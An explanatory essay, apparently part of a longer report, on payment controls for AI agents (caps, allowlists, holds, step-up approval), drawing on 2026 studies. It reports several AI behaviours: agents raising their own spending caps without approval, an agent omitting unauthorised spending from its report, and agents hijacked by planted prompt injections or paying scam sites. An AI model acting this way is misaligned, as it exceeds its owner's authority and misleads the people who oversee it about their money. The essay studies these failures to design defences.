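A hijacked agent resembles an account takeover, because the attacker acts through access that the owner set up. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 test runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operated a crypto wallet, with planted instructions in six of the ten tasks. Both models ignored a fake invoice. Haiku tried to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter stopped it. The one successful attack used fake infrastructure to make the transaction look like what the owner had asked for. An allowlist of full addresses should stop such a payment. Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers had told the agents they were on a test network, which may have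 made them more careful.

An agent on a scam website is more like the victim of an authorised push payment (APP) scam, since nobody has taken control of it and it is still doing its owner's task. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. They tested six models, most of them smaller and cheaper versions. Depending on the model, the agents took the harmful final step in 11% to 35% of runs. They took it in 28% of scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a wallet.

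The agents often noticed a problem and paid anyway, as people sometimes do. In 45% of the runs where the scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk beforehand. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private individual, then sent it even though, according to the website, it wouldn't count towards the rent. Some agents treated the owner's spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. An owner who writes "spend up to $200" in a request may therefore get less protection than they expect, and also needs a cap in the wallet or at the bank.

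When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a website was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams. In tests with three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning to the request that some websites might be scams reduced successful scams by 24 percentage points and completed tasks on legitimate websites by three points. Telling the agents that payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

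Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the same websites, so the results don't show whether agents are easier to deceive than people. They also made sure a warning sign appeared before the final step. Many real scams show no such sign until after the victim has paid, so agents might do worse against them.

The comparison with fraud is weakest for ordinary mistakes. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), 12 models each carried out 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers with real USDC. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed.

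| Main reason for failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Paid twice for the same thing | 55 |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 |
| Gave a wrong final answer | 25 |
| Used unsupported data or misreported a delivery | 12 |
| Accepted an expired quote or an unapproved seller | 10 |
| Filed a wrong expense report | 10 |
| Didn't finish | 8 |

An allowlist of sellers would have addressed at most ten of these failures. A spending cap wouldn't have helped much either. In one task with a budget of $0.024, a seller asked for a second payment for a document the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document from another seller and spent $0.022 in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the second payment but spent less overall, $0.013.

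Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment, which targets the two most common errors. Performance also varied greatly by model. Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) made no payment errors and failed only one task each, while Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times a seller asked it to. These results come from one run per task with tiny budgets, and the researchers' company runs the service they used to access the models.

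Some failures have no counterpart in fraud data. For example, an OpenAI research agent left unauthorised spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, 2026). A bank customer has no reason to hide payments from themselves, so fraud controls don't look for this. An agent's owner should check the bank's or wallet's records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

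These differences matter most for risk scores, which depend on patterns in past fraud. They matter less for a cap or an allowlist, which applies the same rule whatever caused the payment.

### Agents that can approve their own requests

Second factors work well against a thief who lacks the victim's phone, but an agent may be able to read its owner's codes. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten models they tested raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run, even with no attacker involved.

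This is a serious objection to relying on the evidence from human fraud, but the owner has more control over this premise than over the others. The owner can give the agent its own restricted login and no access to the approval device, which puts it in much the same position as a thief who doesn't have the victim's phone.

The controls also have to withstand repeated attempts. In one part of Uchibeke's trial, the rules allowed no payments, but the models had instructions to try. In the 4,960 runs where they tried to pay, they made 9,385 attempts, almost two per run. The program refused every one, but a tired person who had to answer each request might have approved some.

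### How well people review an agent's requests

In many fraud studies, the customer knows what they meant to pay, but someone reviewing an agent's request often has to work out whether it fits a task that began many steps earlier.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an owner who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice records into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

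Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the owner's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
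| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly seems to help, though reviewers take longer and refuse slightly more legitimate requests. The advantage of the last screen over the full log could be due to chance.

Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. Half of the requests in the test were unsafe, far more than a real owner would see, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert. Attention is therefore the weakest of the five premises, and an owner shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent a loss they couldn't bear.

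Software can do some of the reviewing by checking facts it can look up, such as whether an invoice number has already appeared. The system can also refuse any unusual payment that nobody approves, so that a missed review delays a payment instead of letting a theft through. Neither measure helps when a reviewer looks at a harmful request and approves it.

### Lost time and refused payments

Automatic checks take almost no time. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for the program in the payment trial. People are slower, but they can decide in seconds if they are already at the screen. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to review every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

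In practice, most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to look at the request. An eight-second decision can hold up an agent for three hours if its owner is in a meeting. Owners may respond by removing the controls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned approvals off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session.

Spending caps can also block legitimate requests. In the simulated payment system that Uddin and colleagues tested, adding a spending policy reduced total spending from $550 to $400 across six scenarios, but the average success rate fell from 67% to 53%. Of the 30 extra requests that the policy refused, 20 were normal ones that exceeded the low test cap. A typical owner should lose fewer tasks, but lower spending alone doesn't show better protection.

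Owners can limit disruption by using slow controls only for unusual payments. If an agent makes 200 payments a month and five go to new payees, a hold on payments to new payees delays five, while a hold on all payments delays 200. For agents that look for new sellers or trade quickly, though, the assumption that these controls cause little disruption may be false.

### The four controls against the three failures

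The table assumes that the agent can't change the rules.

| Control | Compromised agent | Mistaken agent | Deceived owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Bounds the loss | Bounds the loss | Bounds the loss, unless the owner raises the limit |
| Allowlist | Prevents payments to an attacker who isn't on the list | Prevents payments to unlisted recipients, but doesn't affect wrong payments to listed ones | Prevents the loss until the owner adds the scammer, then doesn't affect it |
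| Hold | Prevents the loss if someone cancels in time, otherwise doesn't affect it | Prevents the loss if someone spots the mistake in time, otherwise doesn't affect it | Doesn't affect the loss, unless the owner has second thoughts or someone else steps in |
| Step-up authentication | Prevents the loss if only the owner can approve and the owner refuses | Prevents the loss if the owner spots the mistake, otherwise doesn't affect it | Doesn't affect the loss, because the owner approves |

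An agent that pays a scam website belongs with the compromised agents here, even though nobody has hijacked it, because the money goes to a criminal whose account the owner has probably never paid before.

The fraud evidence carries over most directly to cases where the owner is deceived, because the same person approves the payment whether or not an agent prepares it. But these are also the cases where the controls have helped human customers least.

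### A daily cap combined with a wait for new payees

Two controls can protect an owner much better together than either does alone. Suppose an attacker takes control of an agent that can reach $50,000, and the owner stops the agent 60 hours later. The attacker's account is not among the existing payees, so the attacker immediately asks to add it. Nobody notices the request.

| Rules | Most that can reach the attacker in 60 hours |
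|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| New payees wait 48 hours, but there is no cap | $50,000 |
| A cap of $2,000 per 24 hours, but no wait | $6,000 |
| Both | $2,000 |

The attacker takes everything after 48 hours if the wait is the only rule. With both rules, the attacker can take $2,000 after 48 hours but can't take the next $2,000 until 72 hours, and the owner stops the agent before then. If the wait were 60 hours or more, the attacker would get nothing.

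The maximum of $2,000 doesn't depend on anyone reading the notice about the new payee. If the owner also has an 80% chance of seeing the notice and canceling in time, the average loss from such an attack falls to $400. As with a cap alone, though, a theft that nobody notices for weeks can still empty the account.

The attacker could also do damage without collecting the money. During the first 48 hours, the agent could send $4,000 to existing payees who weren't owed anything, and the owner would have to ask for it back.

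*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) supports combining rules in this way. It proves that, in a model of crypto wallets, a signed authorisation stays within the owner's instructions only if it restricts the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. Without the time restriction, someone could use an old authorisation after the owner has stopped the agent.

The same policy doesn't prevent a common mistake, such as the agent paying a regular supplier's $900 invoice twice in one day. The supplier isn't new, so there is no wait, and the total of $1,800 is below the cap. The owner may still get the money back, since a supplier who wants to keep a customer will usually refund the second payment or deduct it from the next invoice.

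If the invoice had been for $1,200, the cap would have blocked the second payment that day, but the agent could have made it the next day. Payment software that blocks a second payment on the same invoice number would stop the error for any amount. This check would miss a duplicate that arrived under a new number, so the software should also flag a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within, say, a week.

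### Many agents failing at once

A cap limits each owner's loss, but not the combined loss across owners. If 10,000 owners each have a $2,000 daily cap and take 60 hours to react, an attacker who can exploit all their agents at once could steal up to $60 million.

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance per year of losing $6,000. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents fail in a typical year, and the total loss is around $600,000 and rarely exceeds $800,000. If there is instead a 1% chance per year that a shared flaw makes every agent fail, the average annual loss is still $600,000. But most years have no loss, and a year in which the agents fail has a loss of $60 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach the same conclusion, that adding more agents averages out their independent errors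 but not the risk from an AI model they all share.

Shared flaws have already appeared in payment software. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents* (2026) reports a now-patched flaw in software for x402, the protocol that lets web services charge agents. The flaw could have exposed the full token balance of an agent that signed payments automatically. A cap inside the same software might also have failed, which is a good reason to enforce the cap elsewhere. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, mentions another flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

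Using several models should reduce the risk. In Uchibeke's trial, when the rules included approved recipients, no attack made more than five of the 14 models pay a forbidden recipient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Using different models also doesn't help if all the agents use the same faulty payment software.

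A company that runs many agents can cap their combined spending. With 500 agents, individual caps of $2,000 a day allow a loss of $3 million in 60 hours. A combined cap of $100,000 a day reduces that to $300,000, although one faulty agent could then use up the allowance the others need.

Separate owners can't share a cap in this way, but a bank or wallet provider can watch for many agents adding the same new payee. A wait for new payees is more useful here because one alert owner can protect everyone else. If each owner has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the payee during the wait, the chance that at least one of 100 owners does so is 63%. With 1,000 owners, it is more than 99.9%. The provider then has to block the payee for all customers, and an attacker can make this harder by using a different account for each victim.

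Owners may also find it difficult to recover losses from the company that provides the agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). Unless an exception applies, a business that pays $500 a month could claim at most $6,000, even if its agent lost $50,000.

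Hua and colleagues propose that providers deposit money in advance and pay it out automatically when an agent breaks a specific promise, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list. In their tests, the software detected a violation in 64% of the runs that contained one, and in 80% after they changed the agents to keep clearer records. But a failure that affects many customers at once could exhaust the deposit. In their example, the provider deposits 1 ether and pays 0.1 for each valid claim, so the eleventh customer has to wait until the provider adds more money.
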